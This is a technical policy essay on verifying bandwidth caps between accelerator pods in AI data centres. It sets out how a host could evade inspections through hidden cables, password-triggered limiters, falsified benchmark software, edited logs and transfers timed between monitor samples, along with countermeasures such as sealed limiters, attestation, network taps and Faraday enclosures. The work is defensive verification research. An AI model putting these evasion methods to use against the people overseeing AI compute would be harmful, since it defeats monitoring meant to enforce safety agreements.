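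All of it is physical, however, so the inspector may find ports in use that aren't on the host's map, cables that lead somewhere unexpected, or an undeclared switch. Each node's operating system also normally lists its network devices, although the host controls that list. A bandwidth test alone could expose a hidden path only if the inspector already had a port to test, so it is better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. A technician who finds an unexplained cable can connect a test machine to it and learn within seconds whether it leads to another pod.

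Scher and Thiergart raise the related possibility that someone could alter the approved low-speed cables before delivery so that they carry more than they should. A bandwidth test is the right tool for detecting this, because if a cable is always too fast, the test will measure the excess speed.

Data can leave a computer without a cable, through stray radio signals, heat, vibration and fan noise, and researchers have used these leaks to get data out of machines with no network connection. nacicankaya surveyed these methods and found that radio emissions from memory circuits were among the fastest, at about 1,000 bits per second at three metres and about 100 at seven metres under laboratory conditions. The permitted 1 Mb/s is a thousand times the faster of these rates, so a host would gain almost no bandwidth from such leaks. A purpose-built radio link can be fast enough for training, but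 a speed test would detect it only if it appeared as a port on the node.

### Connections made only between inspections

A host could remove a faster path before the test starts instead of hiding it during the test, and one remote command to a switch may be enough to do this. Volkswagen needed software that could detect an emissions test, but the host's staff would only need to see the inspectors arrive.

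The faster path may also be open for only a small part of the time. In Scher and Thiergart's low-communication example, each pod exchanges 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, which takes 0.16 seconds at 400 Gb/s. A limiter that opened only for these exchanges would be closed 99.97% of the time, and a single 8-second test at a random moment would overlap with an opening about 1.3% of the time. The 2.2-hour schedule would overlap with about a dozen openings, and each would make the tests then under way finish immediately. To avoid this, the host would have to suspend its exchanges for the whole visit.

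Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe the same weakness in their own monitor, which samples every 15 seconds. A host could time its transfers to fall between samples and never set off the high-speed alarm. Their second alarm goes off when the total data sent reaches 2 GB in an hour. Scher and Thiergart's example would send about 47 GB in an hour, so that alarm would catch it.

Switches and network cards usually record when a link is connected or disconnected, and a run that pauses for every visit leaves matching gaps in its own logs. But the host keeps these records and can edit them. Frumusanu's work on phones shows the value of holding a copy. Because he had extracted the list of benchmark names from his phone's original firmware, he could show that the list was gone after an update, although the phone still ran benchmarks faster. Oppo later explained that it had removed the list and that the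 old settings had stayed in the phone's memory until a factory reset.

A bandwidth test alone can catch only a host that disconnects too slowly or too carelessly.

### Readings that pass through the host's software

An all-reduce benchmark normally runs on the host's nodes, under the host's operating system, with the host's copy of the communication library. The host's software therefore reports both the amount of data moved and the time taken. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype has the same weakness. They think an average developer could mask a violation without much effort and a state certainly could. Under their protocol, the host vouches that the monitoring software covers every link between nodes and that nobody has tampered with the figures, neither of which a speed reading establishes.

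A host that already administers its own machines could pass the test and keep a faster path just by having someone change the software. The change could be in the benchmark, the library, the clock or the program that displays the results. It could leave control runs untouched, because the host's software can detect whether the other machine is in the same pod.

A tight cap makes crude falsification visible, because an inspector with a wristwatch can notice if the program finishes instantly but reports 8 seconds. A more careful host would make the software wait 8 seconds before reporting, which would defeat this check. The inspector might still find that the program file differs from the published version, or that counters on a switch along the route show the data arriving in one burst. The counters help only if the host hasn't altered them too.

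In the emissions study, Thompson and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling the exhaust with their own instrument, which revealed the violation. The fault-code scan had found nothing wrong, probably because the engine computer was working as Volkswagen had programmed it. A benchmark on the host's nodes is closer to the fault-code scan. The host's software produces the evidence, so the benchmark can't expose a host that falsifies its results. To catch that, inspectors would have to bring at least part of the measuring equipment themselves.

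### What a large violation would need

These possibilities all look simple for two machines, but a useful violation would involve many more. Meta's run used 122 pods of 128 accelerators, more than 15,000 in total. A host repeating it in secret would have to link all those pods, keep the links working for months, and replace parts as they failed. It would need technicians to install and repair the equipment, network engineers to maintain it, and another team to run the training.

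The host also has to hide the faster path on every visit, just as nacicankaya points out that a host cheating network taps has to succeed in every attempt. If each visit independently had a 20% chance of exposing a hidden network, the host would get through twelve visits only 7% of the time. But a limiter that reliably detects the standard benchmark will detect it on all twelve visits, so repeated visits improve the inspector's odds only if they differ from each other.

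A host also risks exposure if many staff know about a hidden network. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. If 30 people know about the network and each has a 1% chance per year of telling an inspector, there is a 26% chance that at least one will do so within a year. With 200 people, the chance is 87%. Nobody has measured that 1% rate, and it could be far lower in a country where the host is the government and the penalty for talking is severe.

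The Volkswagen case is a reason not to rely too much on this argument. The company sold cars with the cheating software from model year 2009 and admitted it only in September 2015. The EPA lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, but the prospect of penalties did not prevent the cheating. A state that broke an agreement on AI might not face a regulator with comparable powers.

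How many people have to know about the cheating depends on the method. A hidden network of cables requires work at every pod, much of it visible to anyone who walks past. Software can be changed with fewer people involved. Volkswagen could copy the same few calibrations into 590,000 cars, and a host could copy one altered program onto 1,000 limiters, perhaps with only a handful of people aware of it. Inspectors would find no extra cables, and the standard bandwidth test would measure exactly 1 Mb/s at every pod. But because every limiter would run the same program, finding the alteration in one would expose the other 999, just as two Volkswagens were enough to expose the whole fleet.

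## Putting the test under the inspectors' control

When an inspector runs an all-reduce on the host's nodes, the measured speed depends on seven parts of the system, all of which the host controls by default. The benchmark and its communication library move the data and calculate the speed. The operating system passes the data to the network card through a driver (the software that operates the card), and the card runs its own built-in software (firmware). The data then crosses cables and switches while the node's clock times the transfer.

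| Part | Who makes it | What the host could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and library | Public projects and chip makers | Report a false amount or time |
| Operating system and driver | Public projects and card makers | Delay data, or leave a port off the list |
| Firmware | Card maker | Install a version that slows the card during tests |
| Network card | Card maker | Fit a second, undeclared card |
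| Clock | Server maker | Run it fast, so that transfers seem to take longer |
| Switch or limiter | Network equipment maker | Let some traffic through faster |
| Cable | Cable maker | Lay one that isn't on the map |

Inspectors can replace some of these parts and check others, but no single measure covers the whole table.

### Starting the nodes from the inspectors' software

The inspector can bring a system image (a complete copy of an operating system and its programs) and have each sampled node start from it. This replaces the benchmark, library, operating system and driver. However, the host could start the image inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer in which the host's software still controls the clock and the list of devices.

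Attestation is the usual way to check that a machine is running the approved software image. Gloria Z (2026) explains how it works in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. The hardware combines each hash with the value already in a protected register, so the final value depends on every piece of software and the order in which they started. The chip signs this value with its own unique key, and a certificate from the manufacturer ties the key to the chip. The inspector calculates the expected value for the approved image and compares the two. An extra layer of host software under the image would change the value.

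The technology is in commercial use, but support for it is uneven. Google, Microsoft's Azure and Tencent offer virtual machines that can attest to their software. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has its own key and measures its own firmware, although Gloria Z describes support on accelerators as less mature than on CPUs. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, network chips can also attest that they are genuine and have current security updates. That would rule out old or altered firmware on a card, but an inspector also needs to know the card's settings, such as its speed limit, and whether there is another card beside it.

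The host also has physical possession of the chips. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that attackers can infer encryption keys by measuring a chip's power use or radio emissions, and that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. A host that extracted a signing key could sign a false statement about any software. Independent researchers struggle to look for such weaknesses because the designs are secret, and Gloria Z considers this lack of hardware auditability the biggest problem.

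Rival states also have reason to distrust each other's chip manufacturers. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would be relying on the signature of an American company, which answers to the American government. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore treats any chip that the relying party didn't make at home as untrusted, even after an inspection.

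*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding hardware built for this purpose to accelerators. The follow-up report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), set the goal of an auditable, highly secure design that could be in use by 2027. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering by states as an open problem. For now, attestation makes it harder to alter a test program unnoticed, but an inspector can't base a finding of compliance on it.

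### Timing the test from outside

An outside clock stops the host from falsifying the time, but not from holding the data back.

An inspector's stopwatch is more useful in control runs, where the host has to look fast. On the control path, 500 GB has to arrive within ten seconds, a rate of 50 GB/s. A host that had slowed a network card for every test would miss that deadline, and it can't alter the inspector's stopwatch. But the inspector must also check that the data really crossed the link. If a benchmark fills its buffers with a predictable pattern, the receiving machine can generate the pattern itself and claim to have received it. The sender could also pass on a short formula for producing the data. To prevent this, the inspector's own device has to supply random data that the host can't predict, and the receiving machine has to return a hash of what arrived.

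### Test equipment at the edge of the pod

If inspectors need their own device anyway, they can use it to run the test without the host's nodes. They unplug the pod from its uplink, the connection that carries its traffic to and from the outside. They then connect a traffic generator to the inner side of the limiter and a receiver to the outer side, and measure how much traffic gets through. The result doesn't depend on the host's benchmark, driver, firmware, network card or clock.

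Two laptops would be enough to test a 1 Mb/s cap. Only the control run with the limiter open needs faster equipment, which is already on the market. *Validating AI Fabric Without GPUs* (2026), from the test-equipment maker Keysight, describes reproducing NCCL's all-reduce traffic without accelerators. It reports results within 1% of those from real accelerators on the same layout and 400 Gb/s links for most buffer sizes. The emulated run was faster at 256 MB, probably because it spaced out its data differently. Keysight is describing its own product, but an inspector who only has to distinguish 1 Mb/s from 100 Mb/s could tolerate errors many times larger.

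A test at the uplink doesn't cover the pod's other connections, so the inspector has to repeat it where the storage and management networks leave the pod. The test also can't detect a hidden cable that runs from a node straight to the pod next door, or rule out a limiter that lets the host's own traffic through faster than the inspector's.

### Tests that resemble ordinary work

Inspectors can make such a limiter's task harder by copying the host's traffic. Like the Wehe researchers, they could record the packet sizes and timing of real traffic, in this case from serving, then send the same mixture at a hundred times the cap. Another test could imitate low-communication training, with long pauses between large exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest encrypting everything that passes through the limiter to protect the host's privacy. This would also help the inspector, because the limiter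 could then sort traffic only by size, timing and addresses.

However, imitation can't expose a limiter that opens for a password. A host could program its limiter to open whenever a packet contains a secret 64-bit number, which has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. According to Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a 400 Gb/s link can carry at most 595 million packets a second. Even at that rate, trying every number would take almost 1,000 years. The inspector can rule out a password only by examining the limiter's design or supplying a limiter the host didn't program.

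### Tests that leave no spare capacity

The inspector could keep the whole machine busy during the test, so that the host can't run a secret job at the same time. One way is to fill the accelerators' memory with random data, which the host can't compress, and demand hashes of randomly chosen parts. Filling a rack with 13.5 TB of accelerator memory would take four and a half minutes at 400 Gb/s, with the limiter open. The inspector could also give the accelerators a calculation with a known normal running time. A covert training run that took 10% of their capacity would slow the calculation by about 10%.

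This works for memory and computation but not for the network. The covert run in Scher and Thiergart's example needs 13.1 MB/s, or 0.03% of a 400 Gb/s port. Transfer speeds ordinarily vary by far more than that, so the inspector wouldn't notice the missing bandwidth. A full load would force the host to pause the run on the pods under test, but the host could save its progress and resume afterwards.

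### Measuring the limiter instead of the host

A limiter is much easier to test than a cluster. It contains no model weights or user data, and a cluster of 128,000 accelerators in 1,000 pods needs only one for each pod's connection to the compute network. Inspectors can test every limiter before installation without using the host's software, then later check that the same device is installed and behaves as it did in the test.

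#### On the bench

The inspector first connects a traffic generator directly to a receiver with a plain cable, to measure how fast the test equipment can go, and then puts the limiter between them. Without this baseline, the inspector could mistake a slow generator for a working limiter. Amodo Design needed the baseline when it tested equipment on a 400 Gb/s link. Its generator at first ran on the same server as the software under test, and reached only about 35 Gb/s with the smallest packets. Moving the generator to a separate machine helped, but it still couldn't fill the link with the smallest packets. The engineers also had to vary the packets' source addresses, because otherwise all the traffic would have gone to a single processor core.

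The bench test should cover both directions, a range of packet sizes, and the closed and open settings. Packet size matters because the smallest Ethernet frame has 64 bytes but occupies 84 bytes on the cable, so a limiter that counts only the frame lets through 31% more than one that counts all 84. With 9,018-byte frames, the difference is 0.2%. The agreement has to specify which bytes count. The inspector should also cut and restore the power, since a limiter that starts up in its open setting would give the host a fast link after every power failure.

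The measurements don't take long. Amodo Design used six packet sizes, from 64 to 9,000 bytes. With a burst allowance of 1 MB, an 80-second run is long enough to measure a 1 Mb/s cap to within 10%. Running each packet size for 80 seconds in each direction would take 16 minutes for the closed setting. Ten benches working in parallel could test 1,000 limiters this way in about 27 hours.

Bench measurements can't detect a password built into a limiter, so the two sides also need confidence in what the device contains. Lucid Computing proposes letting each side manufacture a limiter and installing the two in series. Traffic then moves no faster than the slower limiter allows, and a password the host built into its own limiter won't unlock the inspector's. Neither side therefore has to trust the other's device.

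Making the limiter as simple as possible would also help. A port whose hardware can't exceed 10 Mb/s needs no software to enforce that maximum. But loading Llama 3.1 405B through it would take about a week, so a host that changes models often will want a limiter that can open. That adds parts that could fail or that someone could alter.

#### The seal

After the bench test, the inspector has to make sure that the same device goes into the data centre and stays unaltered. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes a seal for other inspection equipment that would also work here. The maker sets the electronics in transparent resin mixed with reflective particles, which settle in a random pattern. An auditor photographs the pattern and compares the photograph with the device at later visits. Anyone who cut into the resin would have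 to put thousands of particles back in place to hide the cut.

The seal protects only against physical changes. If the limiter has a port for remote updates, the host could install new software without touching the resin. The maker should leave out remote updates, or the inspector should fill the port with resin too. A seal also can't reveal a cable that goes around the limiter. Cankaya thinks full protection against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future, if ever, and relies on cameras, guards and random inspections as well as seals.

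#### The measurement on site

At each visit, the inspector checks the seals on a random sample of limiters and repeats part of the bench test, comparing each result with that device's earlier reading. This is stricter than comparing the result with the agreed cap, because a limiter that measured 0.98 Mb/s on the bench and 1.2 Mb/s in the data centre needs an explanation even if the agreement allows up to 2 Mb/s.

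If swapping the cables takes two minutes and the measurement 80 seconds, one technician can test 57 limiters in a little over three hours. Only one pod is offline at a time, so the host loses about 400 accelerator-hours, less than half of what it loses when 57 pods test each other. The technician should finish by checking that the pod has no outside connection while its uplink is unplugged. If a node can still reach another pod, some other cable must be carrying the traffic.

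### Amodo's limiter on a network card

Amodo's 2026 prototype is the closest thing so far to a working limiter of this kind. It capped the bandwidth of each server tray (the drawer in a rack that holds one server) using data-processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors, memory and operating system. Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard its success as further evidence that interconnect limits are practical, but they mention it only briefly and report no speeds or attempts to defeat it.

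NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs can limit data rates, attest to their own software and start up independently of the server's operating system, according to *NVIDIA BlueField DPU*, an unofficial guide. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) gives instructions for a "Zero-Trust" mode meant to keep the DPU's services isolated. A host that controls the server would therefore not automatically control the limiter inside it. VIAVI sells a system for benchmarking the DPUs.

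The card can only limit traffic that passes through it, though, and a tray may contain other network cards. A tray is also smaller than the pods that current models need. In a pod of 16 servers, each card would have to allow fast traffic to the other 15 and slow down everything else, which means relying on addresses that the host assigns. A limiter at the pod's uplink avoids this by treating all traffic alike.

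In later bench tests, Amodo tried to use a BlueField-3 to hash all the traffic on a 400 Gb/s link. The card's 16 processor cores were too slow with every method, and its dedicated encryption circuits levelled off at about 162 Gb/s because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice. Amodo concluded that the card wasn't viable for this purpose. Limiting bandwidth is easier because the card doesn't have to process every byte, and at 1 Mb/s there is hardly any traffic. But NVIDIA's claim of 400 Gb/s for the encryption circuits held only for a mode of operation that Amodo couldn't use, so inspectors should measure the open setting themselves instead of relying on the data sheet.

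A DPU is also a small computer running Linux, with far more code to check than a device that only counts bytes and holds back the excess. Cankaya prefers inspection devices that nobody can reprogram. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway for recording a data centre's traffic and aims for a design that doesn't need a processor both sides trust.

### What the host risks

A host has good reasons to object to inspectors' software and devices. The weights of a leading model represent hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, according to IAPS, and thieves could extract them through the main network, the management network or a covert channel. In Cankaya's worst case, an inspecting government works with its own companies to steal weights, code and training data. An inspector's system image would have full control of a node while it ran, and an inspector's device could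 contain a radio transmitter.

The cap offers some protection, because copying Llama 3.1 405B out of a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already uses limits of this kind to guard against the theft of model weights. But when the inspector opens the limiter for a control run, a malicious program could send out 500 GB, more than 60% of the model, in ten seconds at 400 Gb/s. Before the run, the host should either unplug the pod, as the test at the uplink requires anyway, or remove the weights and wipe the memory. Reloading the weights afterwards takes only seconds on the fast setting.

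If the inspectors publish their test program, the host can read it, build its own copy and check that the hash matches the version the nodes start. Publishing the code could also help a limiter recognise the tests, which the inspectors can prevent by choosing the packet sizes, timing and pods at random on the day.

The host can also restrict what leaves the building. In Cankaya's system, confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, and the host receives a copy of everything the inspector's devices send out. A bandwidth test needs to send out very little. If the inspector tests 57 pods against all 1,000 and records only pass or fail, the 55,347 results fit into 7 KB, which the host can check before release. The file should identify pods by numbers that mean nothing outside the site, so that it doesn't reveal which machines the host uses for what.

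Hardware is harder to check than a file. The host could ask the inspectors to deliver 1,100 limiters for 1,000 pods, then take apart 100 chosen at random. If 3% of the limiters contained a transmitter, the chance of finding at least one would be about 95%, assuming the host's engineers recognised it. Inspectors can use the same method on limiters the host supplies.

A host may also fear a false accusation, since inspectors who own the generator, the receiver and the clock could fake any reading. A real violation should show up with either side's equipment, so the agreement could require the parties to repeat any test that suggests a violation with the host's generator before anyone reports the result. Cankaya suggests teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch each other, to prevent individual inspectors from stealing secrets or planting devices.

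### Why the pod still needs a metal box

All these measures apply only to connections the inspectors know about. Traffic from a radio hidden inside a server doesn't pass through the limiter, and unplugging the uplink doesn't stop it.

MIRI's survey lists ways to send data without a network cable, some of which need hardware that an attacker would have to plant.

| Channel | Fastest rate quoted | Multiple of a 1 Mb/s cap | Share of the 105 Mb/s a covert run needs |
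|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in a processor's power use, read from the power line (software only) | 1 kb/s | 0.001 | 0.001% |
| Radio from ordinary memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kb/s | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Ultrasound through 0.7 m of air (planted hardware) | 800 kb/s | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Vibration through 6.4 cm of steel (planted hardware) | 17 Mb/s | 17 | 17% |

None of these channels alone would be enough for Scher and Thiergart's covert run, and the steel result came from clean, flat surfaces with the transmitters firmly attached. But several channels in parallel might be enough, and a single ordinary radio at 5G speeds would be.

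MIRI proposes building a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, around each unit of eight racks. Cables, cooling pipes and air ducts pass through channels with at least two right-angled bends. Inside, a jammer drowns out hidden transmitters with noise, metal sheets separate the racks, and an antenna behind the jammer detects signals that shouldn't be there. To do this, the inspectors' system either pauses the jammer briefly at unpredictable moments or subtracts the noise, whose exact pattern only the inspectors know. Filters remove signals from the power cables. Inspectors can test the enclosure by switching on a jammer inside it and measuring what leaks out.

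The calculation behind it is the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which sets the maximum data rate C of a channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S and N are the strengths of the signal and the noise at the receiver. MIRI calculates that limiting a band 1 GHz wide to 1 kb/s requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. For a data centre with a 1 Mb/s cap, the signal in the same band would have to be only about 1,400 times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion. Shielding that only has to support an interconnect limit could therefore be simpler than MIRI's, which is meant to hold all covert traffic to a few kilobits per second.

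MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and nobody has built the whole system or tried to defeat it.

The enclosure also makes the search for hidden cables much smaller. Instead of looking for cables leaving any of a pod's servers in any direction, the inspector can check the few openings that every cable has to go through, and trace each cable to a limiter or a declared network. An optical fibre can be less than a millimetre thick, so a host could still hide one inside a power cable or a cooling hose. Inspectors would have to open up a random sample of these, along with some of the servers, and compare X-ray images of their parts with those of a known good example. MIRI's survey leaves open whether even taking a device completely apart would reliably expose a component that a state had hidden in it during manufacture.

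## What continuous traffic monitoring adds

An active test measures how much a link can carry on the day of a visit, while passive monitoring records how much it actually carried on every day the monitor was running. The two can give opposite results for the same limiter. If the limiter has failed open but the host has sent no extra traffic through it, a test will detect the fault while the monitor records only ordinary traffic. If the host disables a working limiter overnight to send extra data and restores it before morning, the monitor will record the transfer, but a test the next day will find nothing wrong.

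Much of the measuring equipment is already in place, because network cards and switch ports have traffic counters that keep a running total of the bytes passing through. A monitoring program reads each counter at regular intervals and divides the increase by the time elapsed to get an average speed.

### A trial on two nodes

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a trial of this method on two Azure nodes with two A100 accelerators each, connected by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. They wrote a small program that ran on each node, read the counters for the Ethernet card and the server's internal bus, and sent the readings to a central database. Alarm software compared the readings with thresholds.

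They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, and then served three others that produced text, images and short videos.

| Workload | Traffic between the nodes | Multiple of the 1 MB/s alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 to 3 GB/s on average | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, with nothing in between | 150 to 200 during a burst |
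| Serving text | About 10 KB/s on average | 0.01 |
| Serving images | Peaks near 700 KB/s | 0.7 |
| Serving video | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps | Below 1 |

In the low-communication run, each node trained alone for 500 steps before the two averaged their results. This cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts were still far above any traffic from serving. Video caused less traffic than images because the accelerators spent longer computing each clip.

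Based on these runs, the researchers chose two alarms. One goes off at 1 MB/s, and the other when a node has sent 2 GB within an hour. The second is stricter for steady traffic, since 2 GB an hour averages only 0.56 MB/s. Loading a model sets off both. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which is 70 times the hourly limit.

The gap between training and serving would probably be narrower in a production cluster. During ordinary training, both nodes shared one copy of the model, so every step moved parameters as well as gradients between them. The text server was nearly idle. In the comparison with images, it handled one request every two seconds and wrote answers of about 500 words, or roughly 330 tokens a second on two accelerators. For production hardware, the researchers assume up to 10,000 tokens a second on each accelerator, about 60 times the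 test server's rate per accelerator.

Many services also add traffic by streaming their answers one token at a time and wrapping each token in a few hundred bytes of formatting. nacicankaya calculates that 256 accelerators writing 385,000 tokens a second would send 96 MB/s this way, or 3 MB/s per server, which is three times the alarm threshold. At two bytes per token, the same answers would take 0.77 MB/s across all 256 accelerators. A host with a tight cap would therefore have to add the formatting outside the pod, and an inspector setting an alarm threshold needs to know where that happens.

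### Where the prototype falls short

The monitor sampled only every 15 seconds, so a host could fit its transfers between samples. Sarbakysh and Moskvin judged that a monitor accurate to a millisecond would be a separate project and recommend alarms based on averages or total volume instead.

Because traffic counters keep a running total, the exact timing of readings matters less. If a pod sends 8 GB in a fifth of a second, the counter is 8 GB higher at the next reading, whether that comes after 15 seconds or an hour. The inspector learns the size of the transfer, though not exactly when it happened. Restarting the equipment can reset a counter to zero, so the monitor also has to log every restart.

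The volume threshold still has to match the cap. At 1 Mb/s, a pod can send 450 MB in an hour, so an alarm set at 2 GB per hour would allow more than four times the agreed amount. Without triggering that alarm, the covert run in Scher and Thiergart's example could exchange its 8.12 GB update about once every four hours instead of every ten minutes.

The program's incomplete list of ports and its reliance on the host's own machines are harder to fix in software. However, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install simple monitors and limiters in only a couple of person-weeks, which makes them suitable as a voluntary measure between parties that already have some trust in each other.

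### Network taps

Inspectors can put taps on the network cables to get readings the host can't edit. On optical fibre, a passive tap is a splitter that diverts 5 or 10% of the light to a recording device and lets the rest continue without delay. An active tap receives the signal and retransmits it, which adds a delay, but it can also even out the timing of the packets so that nobody can hide a message in their timing.

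Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south, and traffic inside it east-west. A tap captures traffic that reaches its level of the network and misses traffic that stays below. A tap where the cables leave the building would therefore miss east-west traffic, such as gradients exchanged between two pods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed for this position, which has the same limit. The gateway is meant to stop a host from getting the results of secret work out, but it doesn't directly prevent the work.

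*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that installing a tap on each chip's links to its memory and to other chips would be very difficult. Links between servers are easier to tap because they carry around 100 GB/s instead of terabytes per second and follow more open specifications, but they reveal less about what each chip is doing.

In nacicankaya's scheme, the tap records and signs the time of each message and a hash of its contents, while the host keeps the contents. Later, the inspector picks entries at random and the host supplies the matching data to a separate, secure cluster, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it. According to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 3,200 random checks give a 96% chance of catching a host that has misreported one entry in 1,000.

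Financial markets already use this kind of recording equipment. Regulators require complete, timestamped records of trading, and the German stock exchange collects them with dozens of taps built on reprogrammable chips. nacicankaya has estimated the cost of parts for equipping an AI data centre in this way.

| Position | What the taps would record | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
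| Outer edge | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | A hash and time for everything | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Compute network, between large groups of accelerators | A random 0.01% of the traffic | About 0.2% |
| Compute network, all optical levels | Random samples | 0.2 to 1.5%, rising further down |

Monitoring traffic at the cluster's edge is cheap because little data leaves the building. For a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, nacicankaya estimates about 600 Gb/s of traffic there, and $885,000 in parts to monitor 100 times that much. xAI's Colossus 1, a cluster of that size, cost about $9.3 billion.

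The compute network, by contrast, carries too much traffic to store in full. A group of 256 accelerators can have 256 fibres of 400 Gb/s leading to other groups, which together carry over 200 Tb/s counting both directions. The design therefore puts a splitter on every fibre and uses an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to the recorder.

These figures leave out the guards and enclosures that would stop a host from routing cables around the taps. The storage estimate is also uncertain, because an appendix to the note gives 0.6 to 0.75% but lists component prices that add up to the lower range in the table.

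#### What remains uncertain

A splitter weakens the light on the working link, and many links have little light to spare. Passive taps don't work with standard cabling on short links that use multimode fibre, a cheaper type with a wider core. Even on better fibre, nacicankaya expects a splitter that takes 10% of the light to measurably increase link failures across a large fleet.

Links inside a rack are often copper, which an optical splitter can't tap. Tapping copper would require custom equipment, and manufacturing couldn't start for at least a year. Some of Google's pods contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so a frontier training run could take place inside one pod without its traffic crossing a tap between pods.

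The supply of optical switches is another problem. Sampling the compute networks of all the world's AI clusters would take about 390,000 of them, but one forecast puts output in 2029 at just over 50,000.

No one has shown the complete system working. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype taps. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have not yet tested their gateway in hardware, and their software simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s. *Fides*, an anonymous open-source project to test such taps, reports that Amodo graded 17 engineering tasks needed for taps with recomputation and found only four under way. This account of Amodo's grading is second-hand, and the categories *Fides* lists add up to 18, not 17.

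### A simpler tap for a capped pod

Most of these difficulties come from trying to establish exactly what a cluster computed. An inspector checking a cap needs to know only how many bytes crossed the edge of each pod, and when. The tap therefore belongs on the pod's uplink, on the outer side of the limiter. Copper links inside the pod don't need taps, because the cap doesn't apply there.

The volumes are also much smaller. If 1,000 pods each send 1 Mb/s, the total is 1 Gb/s, less than one ordinary network card can handle. Recording one 8-byte count per second for every pod takes less than 700 MB a day. Inspectors would still need a device at each uplink that can keep up with 400 Gb/s while the limiter is open for loading a model. At nacicankaya's upper price of $10,000 each, 1,000 taps that can also hash at that speed would cost $10 million, just under 0.2% of the price of 128,000 accelerators,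 based on Colossus 1.

Counting bytes also avoids a problem with inspecting content through taps. A host could hide data in a model's answers by choosing between almost equally likely words. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token even if inspectors rerun the model to check its answers, which comes to 40 Mb/s for 200,000 accelerators at full load. Hidden data counts toward a volume cap like any other data, so the host gains nothing by disguising it.

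The drawback is that inspectors can infer very little from a traffic count about the work that produced it. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod takes in fewer tokens during training than during serving, so the volume of incoming text alone would not reveal a training run. Lucid Computing, whose design also measures only total throughput, acknowledges that taps with recomputation can offer stronger guarantees, but its approach doesn't require inspectors to have access to the model's weights or users' unencrypted data.

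### Using a test to check the monitor

An inspector can check a traffic monitor by sending a known amount of data through it while the host's own traffic is paused. For example, the inspector could send 10 MB out of the pod, which takes about 80 seconds at 125 KB/s. The monitor's reading should rise by 4 to 5% more than 10 MB, because each packet also carries addresses and other overhead. The inspector should choose the amount on the spot, so that the host can't prepare a matching reading in advance.

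Sending a known amount of data and checking the monitor's reading would catch faults that an ordinary speed test can't. A monitor that confused bits with bytes would be wrong by a factor of eight, and one attached to the wrong cable would show no increase. Repeating the test on every port the inspector knows about would also reveal gaps in coverage. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's setup, for example, 10 MB sent over the management network would not have appeared in the readings.

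The inspector should repeat the check with the limiter open, because some older equipment can undercount fast traffic. It keeps its totals in 32 bits, so the counter returns to zero after 4.3 GB. At 50 GB/s, that happens every 86 milliseconds, and readings taken every 15 seconds would not show how many times the counter had reset. The monitor could report less than 4.3 GB after a 500 GB transfer. Test equipment like Keysight's could generate the traffic.

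However, monitoring software on the host's nodes could pass this check by counting the inspectors' packets correctly and leaving out the host's own, just as a limiter could treat the two differently. The test is much more informative when the monitor is a sealed tap that the inspectors built, because it then confirms that the tap is still on the right fibre and still counts correctly. The host can also send a known volume itself to check that the inspectors' device isn't overcounting.

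### Between the visits

If a random draw each day decides whether inspectors visit, a host that lifts its bandwidth limits for ten days has only a 29% chance of a visit during that time. A tap on the uplink would record the extra traffic on the first day. The covert run that Scher and Thiergart describe would send about 1.1 TB a day out of each pod, compared with the 10.8 GB that a 1 Mb/s cap allows.

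Monitoring is especially useful for checking the exception for model loading. A tap directly records a pod's long-run average traffic rate, which no speed test can run long enough to measure when the limiter sometimes opens. Loading Llama 3.1 405B should bring 812 GB into the pod and send almost nothing out. A full set of gradients leaving the pod would stand out because, at 812 GB, it equals about a year and a half of output from serving at 17 KB/s. Even the compressed update of 8.12 GB equals five and a half days of output.

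If a run pauses for every visit, the gaps will appear in the traffic record, which the host can't edit, as long as the monitored links carry the run's traffic. After a dozen randomly timed visits, the pattern would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

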